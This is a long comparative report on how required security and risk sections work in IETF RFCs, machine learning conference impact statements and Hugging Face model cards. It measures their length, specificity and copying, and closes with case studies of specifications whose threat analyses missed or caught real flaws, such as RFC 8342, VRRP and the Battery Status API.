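Late additions may also show that review works. Yu (2010) reviewed a draft on how to write IPv6 addresses (the newer, longer kind of internet address) as text. The draft was at last call, the final round of comments before approval, and stated that it raised no security considerations. Yu pointed out that it included an example of software incorrectly checking an address in a security certificate, which could matter if the address determined who was allowed in. Yu also noted that its passage on reporting network abuse could affect operators who had to respond quickly to an attack. The draft figures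 would not distinguish a section rewritten after such a review from one padded to satisfy a reviewer.

Drafts that became RFCs had longer security sections and more security text at every stage than drafts that did not. Whitaker and colleagues think this is probably because those drafts were better developed in general. They also do not blame draft writers for adding security text late, since nobody can analyse a feature before it exists.

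Whitaker and colleagues measured only the words about security, so the draft figures can't show whether any design changed. But a researcher who understood the protocols could use the archive to find out whether the messages, checks or defaults changed after a security section grew.

### Whether the sections are alike

The counts don't show how much of the text is repetition or irrelevant material that authors include because they think they should. Whitaker and colleagues say their methods can't measure this because a program would have to understand what the text means.

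*Methodology for Researching Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden, 2019) proposed a survey in which people would read and classify published sections before anyone rewrote the guidelines. A 2020 draft with the same title, by McFadden and Alan Mills of the University of the West of England, suggested counting how many words come before a given subject in a section, to see whether authors now mention some threats sooner than they used to.

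*Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) sets out the most detailed plan for studying these sections. Researchers would record each RFC's date, the part of the IETF it came from, the length of its security section, whether that section gave examples, and whether it merely extended the section of an earlier RFC. They would then sort the sections by type, perhaps into "extensive" and "limited". Because the work needs human readers, McFadden and Mills proposed restricting it to recent years. In their August 2020 slides, *Analyzing Security Considerations*, Mills and McFadden (2020) said that nobody had carried out the plan yet. The draft describing the plan expired in March 2021.

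McFadden and Mills ran a smaller experiment to find out whether RFC authors wrote differently after major security incidents. They used two programs to extract the security sections of RFCs from 2003 to 2019 and count the words in each year. They reported "no significant re-wording". Five of the ten most common words in 2004 were still in the top ten in 2019: "security", "may", "information", "message" and "attack".

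This is weak evidence that the sections are boilerplate, because careful analyses of quite different protocols would also use the words "message" and "attack" often. A few long documents probably have a large influence on the results, since "printer" is among the 75 most common words for the whole period and "xmpp-grid" is in the top ten for 2019. The list of ignored words includes "tl", apparently what remains of "TLS" after the program removes the final "s", so the count may have missed changes in how often authors rely on TLS.

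McFadden and Mills also counted how often security sections use the words that IETF standards put in capitals to mark obligations. MAY, which marks an option, was the most common every year, while SHOULD, which marks a recommendation, rarely reached the top 100. However, the count seems to have been case-insensitive, so a phrase such as "an attacker may" would have counted as an option.

Counting which other RFCs the sections cite was a more promising idea. RFC 4301, which describes IPsec, a way of encrypting internet traffic, was the most cited in 2009. McFadden and Mills suspected that many of these citations came from sections that only pointed to RFC 4301's own security section, and wondered whether in some cases "lip service is all that is occurring". Their brief look at recent sections also suggested that a set of standard types had emerged. Readers would still have to check whether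 a citation was a substitute for analysis or a sensible way to avoid repeating it.

### From better text to safer products

Whitaker and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate goal is more trustworthy products, and that it would be "very difficult (if not impossible)" to evaluate satisfactorily whether better sections help achieve it. A researcher would need to count the flaws in each design, in the software built from it, and in how people set that software up. These counts are hard to get for a single standard, and they also depend on the programmers' skill.

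At about the same time, Matt Lewis of the security firm NCC Group tried to connect RFCs to vulnerabilities. Lewis (2021), *Investigating Potential Security Vulnerability Manifestation through Various Analyses & Inferences*, analyzed almost 8,900 RFCs, partly with a graph database, which stores items and the links between them. Lewis called the security requirements across the series arguably inconsistent and suggested that this perhaps helps explain vulnerabilities in both protocol designs and products. The hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would require checking whether RFCs with weaker security requirements lead to more vulnerabilities than similar RFCs with stronger ones. NCC Group published the programs used in the analysis.

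A more direct approach is to compare the text with actual products. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) did this for QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic. It took the recommendations from the security sections of the QUIC RFCs and searched each implementation for signs that its programmers had followed them, simplifying some of the criteria to keep the work manageable. Such a check can show whether programmers follow a security section, but not whether they would have done the same without it or whether attackers succeed less often as a result.

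*The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) starts with software vulnerabilities and traces them back to vague or inconsistent wording across many RFCs. It covers the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, which lets networks prove they are entitled to announce particular internet addresses. Its reviewers praised the method but questioned the causes it identified. When two programs behave differently, the RFC may be at fault, or the programmers may have made different but harmless choices that the RFC allows. The study also concerns the whole text of the RFCs, and a clear security section would not necessarily fix a vague instruction elsewhere.

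Where a warning appears can also matter. Whitaker and colleagues could not decide whether to put all the security text in one section, where readers can find it, or next to the features it concerns. *Our Latest Black Hat Asia Talk*, the security company DREAM's account of its own research tool, gives an example from the RFC for Kerberos, a widely used login system. An early section warns that attackers can alter unprotected DNS records. A later one tells programmers how to find the login server through DNS but does not repeat the warning or refer back to it. DREAM links this gap to a vulnerability it disclosed, CVE-2025-59088. The warning was specific and correct, and would count in Whitaker and colleagues' total, but a programmer who read only the later section would miss it.

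### Attempts to revise the guidelines

The 2003 guidelines are still in force, although people have tried to change them for more than a decade. According to McFadden and Mills, an IAB workshop report from December 2015 said the IETF might be ready to start an update dealing with pervasive monitoring. Nir and Westerlund published the only version of their draft replacement in August 2016, and it expired the following February. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone revises them, so a draft may expire for lack of volunteers without anyone rejecting it.

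The next attempt started from the threat model. By 2020 much internet traffic was encrypted, which stops many of the network attackers that the guidelines focus on, and other dangers had become relatively more important. Arkko wrote that a model concerned only with protecting communications "may not entirely match today's reality". In *Some possible BCP 72 additions*, Arkko presented the idea to the IETF's security area in 2020 as a set of small additions, and stressed that they should not weaken existing protection for communications. Arkko and Farrell (2021) set out the proposed changes in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*. The last version dates from February 2021 and expired that August.

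The one change that succeeded covered the short-lived numbers in packets and queries. According to the IETF's record, it began as part of a longer document that had to be split into three. A privacy research group adopted two of the parts but not the one that amended the guidelines. That part was too small to justify its own working group, so an area director sponsored it.

The analyses can also go out of date. On the W3C list in March 2026, Tom Jones objected to required threat analyses because they seem to assume that designers can give the final word on threats when they write the specification. Sporny replied that nobody was assuming this. The two positions are compatible if someone later revises the analysis, but revising the analysis in an RFC means publishing another document.

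Nobody appears to have repeated Whitaker and colleagues' count for RFCs published since August 2018, but a proposed rule may allow a better study. In early 2026 the IETF was considering a draft that would require every future RFC to have a section on operational considerations, meaning how people will run and manage the protocol. The draft includes a checklist of questions for authors. McCall's *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03* (2026), written for the Security Directorate that March, found that the draft still had issues. If the IETF adopts the rule, researchers could record what authors write about operations before it takes effect, note when reviewers start to enforce it, and compare the changes with those in the security sections of the same RFCs.

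## What AI papers and model cards say when asked about risk

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to discuss its effects on society. In 2021 it replaced the requirement with a checklist for authors, so researchers can see what happened to the statements once the rule was gone. They can't do this for RFCs, because the RFC rule has stayed in force since 1993.

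Hugging Face, a large public website for sharing AI models, makes a weaker request of developers. Its model card template has a heading for risks, but developers may leave that section blank, and most of those who keep the heading write nothing under it.

### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

The NeurIPS rule followed a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that authors discuss both the harms and the benefits of their research during peer review. NeurIPS asked for a section on the "broader impact" of the work, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences, both good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit.

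*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the official guidance was short and partly contradictory. According to one page, the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to the call for papers, it might reject a paper on ethical grounds. The conference also provided a sentence that researchers could use for theoretical work: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

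Authors were very unlikely to face a penalty for a poor statement. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. Of the more than 9,000 papers submitted that year, only 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised them. In the author's-choice model, p was close to zero, so the rule should have produced careful analysis only from authors who valued the exercise for its own sake.

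A survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault fits that prediction. Most finished the statement in under two hours, and almost half in under one. But 16% asked someone outside their team for help, and some supporters of the rule said thinking the question through was the most valuable part.

### What the statements contained

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. To find authors who had effectively declined to write one, they assumed that every statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 opt-outs (10% of the papers), some consisting only of the words "Not applicable".

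Opt-outs were most common in fields where authors probably had least to discuss. About a quarter of papers on theory and on optimization opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Even so, about three quarters of theory papers included a statement, although the conference had told their authors they need not write one. The 60-word threshold may make the statements look more substantive than they were, since a long statement can also be empty.

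The average statement had 169 words, about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use at greater length than any reviewer would have demanded, and the paper credited the people who had worked on the threat analysis. Length is a poor guide to concern, though. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 in papers from China, a difference that may partly reflect how easily people write in English.

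Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative". The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and a fifth of statements contained no synonym of "negative". They call this count a crude proxy. It misses benefits described in other words, such as a statement that a method could help hospitals.

Reading the statements gives a better idea of how specific they were. Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements in random order and grouped passages into themes, revising the groups as new themes appeared. They stopped after 300 statements, when reading more added little, and then counted how often each theme occurred. One author did the coding and the others met to discuss it, so the percentages depend heavily on one reader's judgement.

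Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of the statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). Only 6% covered jobs, and another 6% covered effects on the media, such as faked images. Efficiency is usually a selling point, and authors often did not explain how a faster method would affect anyone outside the field.

Some statements described only benefits. Others praised the work at length and then added a brief caveat. One paper on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward, ended with the caveat that any such method might have military uses and that "Our work is no exception." That caveat is boilerplate, since it would fit every other paper on the subject. At the other extreme, one team worked through what its method would mean for parole decisions. Sixty-four percent of the statements identified somebody the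 work might affect, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.

Most authors described consequences in retrospect, so Nanayakkara and colleagues think they wrote the statement at the end of their research. The conference announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced, which made the first year a hard test. An author who knows about the question from the start of a project may treat it differently.

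### After the rule ended

NeurIPS did not keep the rule long enough to find out. The 2021 chairs surveyed authors and concluded that they wanted more guidance and more flexibility. A new checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors no longer needed a separate section, and anything they wrote about impacts counted towards the page limit, although the conference allowed an extra page. But review became stricter, because the chairs could now reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

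The number of statements fell sharply after 2020, when 90% of papers had one that was more than an opt-out. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They also read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of social impact. With a sample that small, up to about a fifth of the 1,566 could still have had one, but even then fewer than half of all the 2021 papers would have had a statement.

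This is better evidence than the RFC counts that a rule affects the first test, presence. NeurIPS removed the rule within a year, while the field and its concerns changed comparatively little. The page limit may explain part of the drop, but most of the 2020 statements probably existed only because NeurIPS required them.

Authors who continued voluntarily did not write longer statements. The median statement in the body of a paper had 113 words. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the statements and found that 36% discussed benefits, although the conference had asked about harms. In 14%, the authors blamed possible harm on malicious users. Another 8% said that theoretical work has no social impact. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five papers (2%) the authors had put one into practice. One of the five remedies was a faster algorithm to reduce the energy that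 large models use, but the authors may have wanted a faster algorithm anyway as a technical achievement.

The same study examined all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. In two thirds of the reviews, reviewers recommended adding text, and in 6% they recommended removing something. In one case a reviewer objected to a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn, and the authors agreed to change the research itself by using a different collection. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are private, so the study is missing the cases in which ethics review may have had the most effect. Nobody checked whether authors kept their promises when the conference accepted their papers without conditions.

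The checklist is still in use. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of what happens to flagged papers when authors resubmit them, cites the guidelines for the 2026 version.

### The ready-made sentence at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires a statement on broader impact. Its 2026 call for papers told authors to put the statement in a section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. The wording of this instruction was almost identical to that used by NeurIPS in 2020. But where the consequences are those "well established" for machine learning research in general, authors may instead copy two sentences word for word, stating that the goal of the work is to advance the field and that it has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

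That text is boilerplate by design. It resembles the old RFC line "Security issues are not discussed in this memo", which the Bell Labs workshop wanted to abolish in 1997, but here the conference supplies the wording.

ICML's standard sentence saves time for the authors of thousands of papers that prove theorems or speed up training, who would otherwise invent consequences to fill the space. It also lets readers see at once that these authors had nothing particular to report. It is more candid than the 2020 NeurIPS sentence because authors who use it acknowledge that consequences exist. However, authors whose work does carry a particular risk can easily use the same sentence to avoid discussing it. ICML tries to discourage this by warning authors that an ethics reviewer will see the sentence if somebody flags the paper. ICML's *Research Ethics* separately expects authors to make a reasonable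 effort to identify risks directly tied to their work, and encourages them to propose remedies.

How much the warning deters depends on how often reviewers flag papers. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions to its main track and had 56 ethics reviewers, one for every 427 papers. Ordinary reviewers, who also have to assess the research, must notice a problem before ethics reviewers get involved. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. ICML also received 743 position papers, which argue for a view on the field. It exempts these from the impact statement because the paper itself should explain its impact.

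Nobody appears to have published a count of how many authors use the ready-made text, though counting would be easy because the wording is fixed and the proceedings are public. ICML has also begun to publish the originally submitted version of each accepted paper alongside the final version and the anonymous reviews, so a researcher could find out how many authors began with the standard sentence and replaced it after a reviewer objected.

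### Risk sections on Hugging Face

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, and Hugging Face later made it the page visitors see when they open a model on its site. No conference or committee approves the card before publication. Developers who write about risk do so for their users, for their reputation or out of habit.

For years, few model cards had a section on risk. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from October 2022 and found a section on risks and limitations in only 17%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share was 39%. Schölzel's *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (2024) tracked models with at least three likes and searched their cards for headings with words such as "risk", "bias" or "safety". The share of cards with such a heading rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over the three years to September 2023. After controlling for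 lasting differences between models, having a risk section was associated with about 20 more likes. Schölzel warns that the popularity may have come first, since developers have more reason to document a model that many people use.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 450,000 model cards from July 2024 in *RiskRAG*, a paper that mainly presents and tests a tool for drafting risk reports. They found that 14% of the cards mentioned risks and that 96% of those had copied their risk text from a small set of cards. The full count, in a second paper by the same team, does not support the quick reading that tens of thousands of developers pasted in somebody else's warnings.

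### How the copying was counted

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded every model card on the site and used a program to find sections about risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. If several cards had exactly the same text in those sections, they kept the card with the most downloads and counted the rest as duplicates.

| Cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number |
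|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 |
| Risk section is the template, never filled in | 52,983 |
| Risk section has no real content for another reason, such as only referring to another card | 1,465 |
| Risk section contains information about risks | 9,668 |
| Cards kept after removing duplicates | 2,672 |

Most of the "copies" are unfilled templates. The program counts these as duplicates because developers who leave the template untouched all have the same text. The team kept 2,672 cards. The remaining 61,444 are duplicates or empty sections, and 86% of these are the unfilled template. Among the 9,668 cards with information about risks, about 7,000 (72%) repeat another card.

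While 14% of all cards have the risk heading, only 2.1% contain information about risks, and 0.6% contain risk text of their own.

The matching is strict, so a card that changed one word of a borrowed warning counts as original. Rao and colleagues mention that many sections are slightly altered copies, so 72% is probably too low. They also did not trace who copied whom, and the most downloaded card in a group may not have had the text first.

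Between 2022 and 2024 the number of model cards grew 14-fold, while the number with real risk information only a little more than doubled. Their share fell from about 13% to 2%. (There are two reported totals for 2022, and the other would make the starting share 16%.) Hardly any risk sections were blank in the 2022 data. Hugging Face released new templates and a tool for creating cards in December 2022, two months after that snapshot, so the new template probably explains many of the later blank sections. If so, adding a risk prompt without enforcement put a heading on tens of thousands of cards but led to very few analyses.

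### Developers' warnings and recorded harm

The same team asked whether developers warn about the harms that actually occur. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extract each risk from the model cards and assign it to one of seven categories. GPT-4o agreed with human readers on the extraction for 90% of 50 sampled cards, and on the category for 84% of 50 sampled risks. The team then compared the results with the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly written by researchers, and the AI Incident Database, which had recorded 869 harmful incidents from news reports by January 2025.

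| Kind of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and failures of the model | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

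The top row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

Developers concentrate on problems they can observe while building a model, and those account for half of the recorded incidents. They rarely mention deliberate misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Most cards leave out who might attack and how, which is where a threat model is supposed to start.

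The comparison is rough. The developers' column counts every repetition, so a few widely copied cards can strongly influence it. News reports cover sudden harm to identifiable people more than slow damage to the environment or to working life. The incidents also involve every sort of AI system, many of them unrelated to Hugging Face.

Some of the risk text is specific enough for a user to test. Some developers warned that a model did badly on images with compression flaws, failed on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or had "biases toward anime female characters". Others wrote that a model "makes mistakes" or is "not immune from issues that plague modern large language models", which would be true of any language model on the site.

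### The most popular open models

Most of the 461,181 cards belong to models that hardly anyone uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with the most downloads as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had what the study calls safety-specific fields.

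That figure is not comparable with the 14% above, because Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related words anywhere in the documentation, while the other team looked for sections. A keyword can appear in a card without any analysis around it. Chae and colleagues based their word list on categories from the US standards agency NIST. Words about information security appeared in the documentation for 288 models, and words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appeared for 256.

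Among these 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of the keywords a card contained. The company behind the model mattered much more, and cards from the same company tended to resemble each other. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. This suggests that companies have house styles and that user demand does little to change them. It also fits the economic argument that developers gain too little from voluntary documentation.

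Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing what the developers had tested, how the model had failed or which kinds of attack made the problem worse. The study is a position paper arguing for a new template, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the old one. They answer critics of mandated disclosure by arguing that model card readers, unlike patients given consent forms, are technically skilled.

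### When copied text is legitimate

Many models on Hugging Face are existing base models that a developer has trained further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Rao and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the copying, because the developer may reuse the base model's risk section. A fine-tuned model will usually keep any prejudices its base model learned from its training data, so rewording the warning would help nobody.

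Liu and colleagues found many conference papers in which researchers made a similar argument, that their work had the same risks as the rest of its subfield and added none. One team noted that all clustering methods, which sort data into groups, can raise fairness and privacy problems, and expected its own work to raise no new ones. Some ethics reviewers agreed that a shared problem was no reason to reject a single paper. Another, reviewing a paper that trained a model jointly on data held by several parties, accepted that the ethical issues came from the general technique. But because the paper used health data, the reviewer asked for an explanation of how the known criticisms applied in that case.

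That request suggests a workable test for model cards. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general language model on hospital notes. The base model's warnings about bias and invented facts still apply, so copying them is reasonable. But the new model may also repeat details about patients, and doctors may rely on it in ways that the base model's developer never considered. A copied section would be accurate but omit both dangers. Fine-tuning can also make a copied warning obsolete. Rao and colleagues give the example of two image generators that need different warnings because one was trained on explicit pictures and the other on safe ones.

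Inherited text is therefore adequate if the developer identifies the base model and adds what the new training and intended use have changed. Linking to the base model's card would often be better than copying it, because a copy misses later corrections. Yet *The AI Model Risk Catalog* counts a section that only refers to another card as having no substance. The same problem arises in the IETF record, where a security section that only cites another RFC may reflect either laziness or good judgment.

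Some developers train models on text that another model generated, or on another model's judgements of good and bad answers. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way, so users often cannot tell which earlier model shaped the new one's behaviour. Their proposed template puts these origins ahead of test scores.

Nobody has yet determined how many of the 61,444 copies are inherited warnings and how many were made without thought. Inheritance can explain at most the roughly 7,000 cards that repeat real risk information and the 1,465 without content of their own, which together make up about 14% of the copies. It cannot explain the other 52,983, which are blank templates with no warning to inherit.

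### Comparison with the internet record

Risk sections are generally more common where the requirement is stronger. RFCs, which the steering group can hold up, included the section 94% of the time in the decade after the 1993 rule and 99% of the time later. At NeurIPS in 2020, every accepted paper included a statement, and nine in ten statements were real attempts. When NeurIPS only encouraged statements, a third of authors wrote one. On Hugging Face, where nobody reviews model cards, one in fifty had any content about risk.

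The RFC record from before the rule fits this pattern less well. About six in seven RFCs from the three years before October 1993 already had the section, while only a third of NeurIPS authors wrote a statement in the first year after their requirement lapsed. The RFC series had a single editor and a small community in which the heading had become customary, whereas NeurIPS authors had only one year to form a habit. The early RFC sections were also so short that they contained little more than the heading.

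Specificity is harder to compare because each group of researchers measured something different, but the documents are similar in length. Authors in both fields were asked to discuss risk with little guidance on what to include, and they wrote about a paragraph. Security sections averaged 170 words in the decade after the 1993 rule, and NeurIPS statements averaged 169.

The range of topics was also narrow in both fields. RFC authors mentioned on average fewer than one of ten standard security topics in that decade, and NeurIPS authors repeatedly discussed efficiency, bias, robustness and privacy. Some repetition is reasonable, since the same few problems affect many protocols and models. The evidence differs, though, because the RFC researchers only counted keywords, while the NeurIPS researchers read the statements, as McFadden and Mills proposed to do for RFCs.

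The Hugging Face study went furthest in measuring duplication, and its exact-match method would be simple to apply to the RFC series. The method would probably find less duplication there, because RFC authors have no blank template to leave in place and a reviewer would notice one. It would still miss most boilerplate, because changing the protocol's name in a sentence like "Implementers should run Knock over TLS" is enough to prevent an exact match.

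## Internet specifications where the analysis failed or helped

Checking whether a threat analysis was correct requires comparing each specification's security section with what attackers or researchers later did to the design. Counting words and copied text can't show this.

### A wrong claim in RFC 8342

*Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (RFC 8342; Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2018) describes how network equipment should store its settings. The design keeps the configuration an operator has asked for in one store, called a datastore, and the actual state of the equipment in another. The security section is 115 words long, close to the median for an RFC, and includes the claim, in its second sentence, that the design "has no security impact on the Internet".

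The rest of the section is more careful. Bjorklund and colleagues explained why the IETF's security guidelines for this kind of document did not apply. They also warned of a possible small leak, since a label recording where each setting came from might reveal which protocols a device was running. But they did not mention denial of service, although Rescorla and Korver require every author to identify such attacks.

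In *AIM-SDN*, Dixit, Doupé and colleagues (2018) tested two programs that use this kind of storage, OpenDaylight and ONOS. Both are controllers, which set the traffic rules for all the switches in a network from one place, and several manufacturers build commercial products on them. If a traffic rule has a time limit, the switch deletes the rule when the limit passes, but the copy in the configuration datastore remains because the design doesn't specify which component should remove it.

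Dixit and colleagues kept adding rules through an application that had permission to do so. OpenDaylight's services began to fail at about 20,000 rules but recovered. At about 60,000 rules, after 100 minutes, the controller ran out of memory and shut down. The leftover rules also allowed a subtler attack. When a switch loses its connection and reconnects, the controller resends every stored rule, including expired ones, each with its full time limit. An attacker who can force a reconnection just before each expiry can keep a temporary permission open indefinitely. The vendors confirmed the flaws, three of which received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

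The false sentence in RFC 8342 can't have caused these flaws, because the controllers were already in wide use when the IETF published the RFC in March 2018. Someone could also argue that the controller's programmers are responsible for deleting old rules, and that an attacker who already has a trusted application can do damage in other ways. Dixit and colleagues reply that the design itself has no concept of who owns a setting and doesn't guarantee that the two stores will agree. Their argument is stronger, because programmers who read "no security impact" had no reason to watch for problems. One sentence asking them to limit how many rules an application can store, and to decide which component deletes expired ones, would have covered both attacks.

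RFC 8342 includes a threat analysis, and its remark about the label makes that analysis partly specific. The analysis missed the main danger, and the steering group approved the RFC anyway.

### "Just use IPsec"

Bellovin (2009), in *Guidelines for Specifying the Use of IPsec Version 2*, complained that the security sections of many drafts in effect told readers to "just use IPsec". According to Bellovin, this advice often left users with no protection. Programs usually had no way to request IPsec or find out whether it was on, and some versions could only protect all the traffic between two machines or none of it. Many cheap devices didn't support IPsec, and Bellovin wrote that if most users of a protocol can't run it, specifying it is "tantamount to saying 'turn off security'".

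An earlier RFC specified IPsec to protect Neighbor Discovery, the protocol machines on a local network use to find each other, but this advice was close to impossible to follow. IPsec's automatic key exchange sends ordinary packets between two machines. They can't send those packets until Neighbor Discovery has finished, so they can't agree on keys in time to protect it.

Bellovin lists nine questions that an author who relies on IPsec has to answer, including which traffic to protect, how the machines will obtain keys, how each will identify the other, and whether the products involved support IPsec. Bellovin then works through the questions for BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach, but leaves open whether enough routers could run the necessary version of IPsec, and tells the working group and the steering group to settle this before they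 choose it.

A section that only recommends IPsec fails the specificity test, as does "Implementers should run Knock over TLS". Rescorla and Korver had already ruled this out in 2003 and cited an unfinished document by Bellovin on the same subject, but the IETF still saw a need to publish the advice in 2009. Bellovin doesn't say how many sections had this problem, and his complaint is about drafts, so reviewers may have caught many of them before publication.

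### A defence that VRRP gave up

The Virtual Router Redundancy Protocol (VRRP) lets several routers share one address. One of them, the master, sends regular announcements, and a spare takes over if they stop. An attacker who poses as the master can redirect or block the whole network's traffic. The 1998 version therefore offered three levels of authentication: none, an unencrypted password, and a cryptographic check. The specification's security section explained when each was suitable.

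Rescorla and Korver reprinted that section in 2003 as a good example, but they criticised it for relying on plain passwords, which help only if nobody on the local network is hostile. That is often unrealistic. They added their own analysis and concluded that authentication in VRRP was "a bad idea". An attacker on the same local network can redirect traffic anyway by forging ARP messages, which tell machines which hardware address belongs to which internet address. Authentication can also make the network unstable. If an administrator gives two routers different passwords, each ignores the other's announcements and both become master.

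Nine months later, the IETF published a revision without authentication. Hinden (2004) wrote in *Virtual Router Redundancy Protocol (VRRP)* that "operational experience and further analysis" had shown that the earlier methods gave no real security. The revision kept a simpler defence. Routers lower a counter in each packet they forward, and VRRP accepts only announcements whose counter is still at its maximum, which means they came from the local network.

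A required review played a part, according to the IETF's *Virtual Router Redundancy Protocol (VRRP)* (2004), the public log of the revision's drafts and votes. On 29 October 2003, Russ Housley, a member of the steering group, entered a "discuss" position. Housley argued that the draft was removing authentication even though the section's statement that a hostile router could become master proved the need for it, and asked for a statement of the harm such a router could do. Housley dropped the objection on 4 February 2004, a new draft appeared the next day, and the steering group approved it a week later. According to the published section, a hostile machine on the local network can cause the same disruption without VRRP.

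VRRP comes closest of these cases to passing the third test, because the analysis was specific and the design changed in the recommended direction. It is harder to show that the analysis caused the change. The VRRP group had been revising the protocol since 1999 and may have decided to drop authentication before Rescorla and Korver published. Both documents acknowledge comments from Steve Bellovin, so the argument in both may have come from him. Housley's objection led to a better explanation but did not change the design.

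The outcome also shows the value of judgement in a required review, because a reviewer who mechanically applied the steering group's general demand for strong authentication would have kept a feature that made networks less stable. Nobody appears to have measured whether networks failed less often after the change. The IETF has since replaced the 2004 version twice, most recently with *Virtual Router Redundancy Protocol (VRRP) Version 3 for IPv4 and IPv6* (Lindem and Dogra, 2024).

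### The battery that identified its owner

The W3C's Battery Status API let a website read how much charge a visitor's device had left so that it could, for example, switch off demanding features when the battery was low. Its designers judged that this information had minimal impact on privacy, so browsers were allowed to share it without asking the user.

Researchers then showed that websites could use the feature to track people. The charge level alone can't identify a device, since many devices will be at, say, 43% at the same time, but the feature also estimated how many seconds the battery would last. If two websites receive the same unusual combination of charge level and time remaining at almost the same moment, the visits probably came from the same device, even if its owner has deleted the cookies that would normally link them.

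*Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) traces the history of the Battery Status API and reports that most scripts using it in late 2016 did so to recognise visitors. Mozilla removed websites' access to it in Firefox, and other browser makers removed or restricted it.

The privacy text was specific to batteries, but its conclusion was wrong. It did more damage than an empty section would have, because the designers used it to justify not asking for permission. The design changed only after outside researchers had supplied the analysis, and by then trackers were already exploiting the feature. According to Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, the W3C's process rarely included a privacy review before 2013. If the designers had honestly answered the minimum-information question in the W3C's later questionnaire, they would probably have rounded the battery figures.

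### Standards that name no attacker

Other standards bodies publish specifications without any equivalent of the security section. Whitaker and colleagues give the example of 5G authentication, in which a phone and a mobile network identify each other. Researchers had to read hundreds of pages of standards to work out what the procedure was apparently meant to guarantee, and they presented a short statement of those goals as a substantial contribution. One team, led by David Basin, concluded that the procedure met some critical goals only under assumptions the standard did not state.

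Without stated goals, a reviewer can't say whether a design has failed. But the 5G case doesn't show that the designers had no goals in mind, or that a required section would have exposed the missing assumptions. Authors who leave an assumption out of hundreds of pages may also leave it out of a security section.

Morgner and Benenson's study of the smart-home standard ZigBee offers more direct evidence because they traced particular flaws to particular design decisions. An earlier ZigBee specification, for energy meters, included a simple type of radio message for "limited, insecure, and possibly anonymous exchange of information". One intended use was a refrigerator magnet that displays the current price of electricity. The designers of the home-lighting standard reused this type of message to let a remote control add a new bulb to a network, which involves sending the bulb the network's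 secret key. They relied on signal strength to ensure that only a nearby device could take part.

An attacker could use these messages to make bulbs blink for hours or to disconnect them permanently from their network. After a key shared by the manufacturers leaked, an attacker could also read the network key and take full control. ZigBee 3.0, released in 2016, kept this way of adding devices as an option and did not replace the leaked key.

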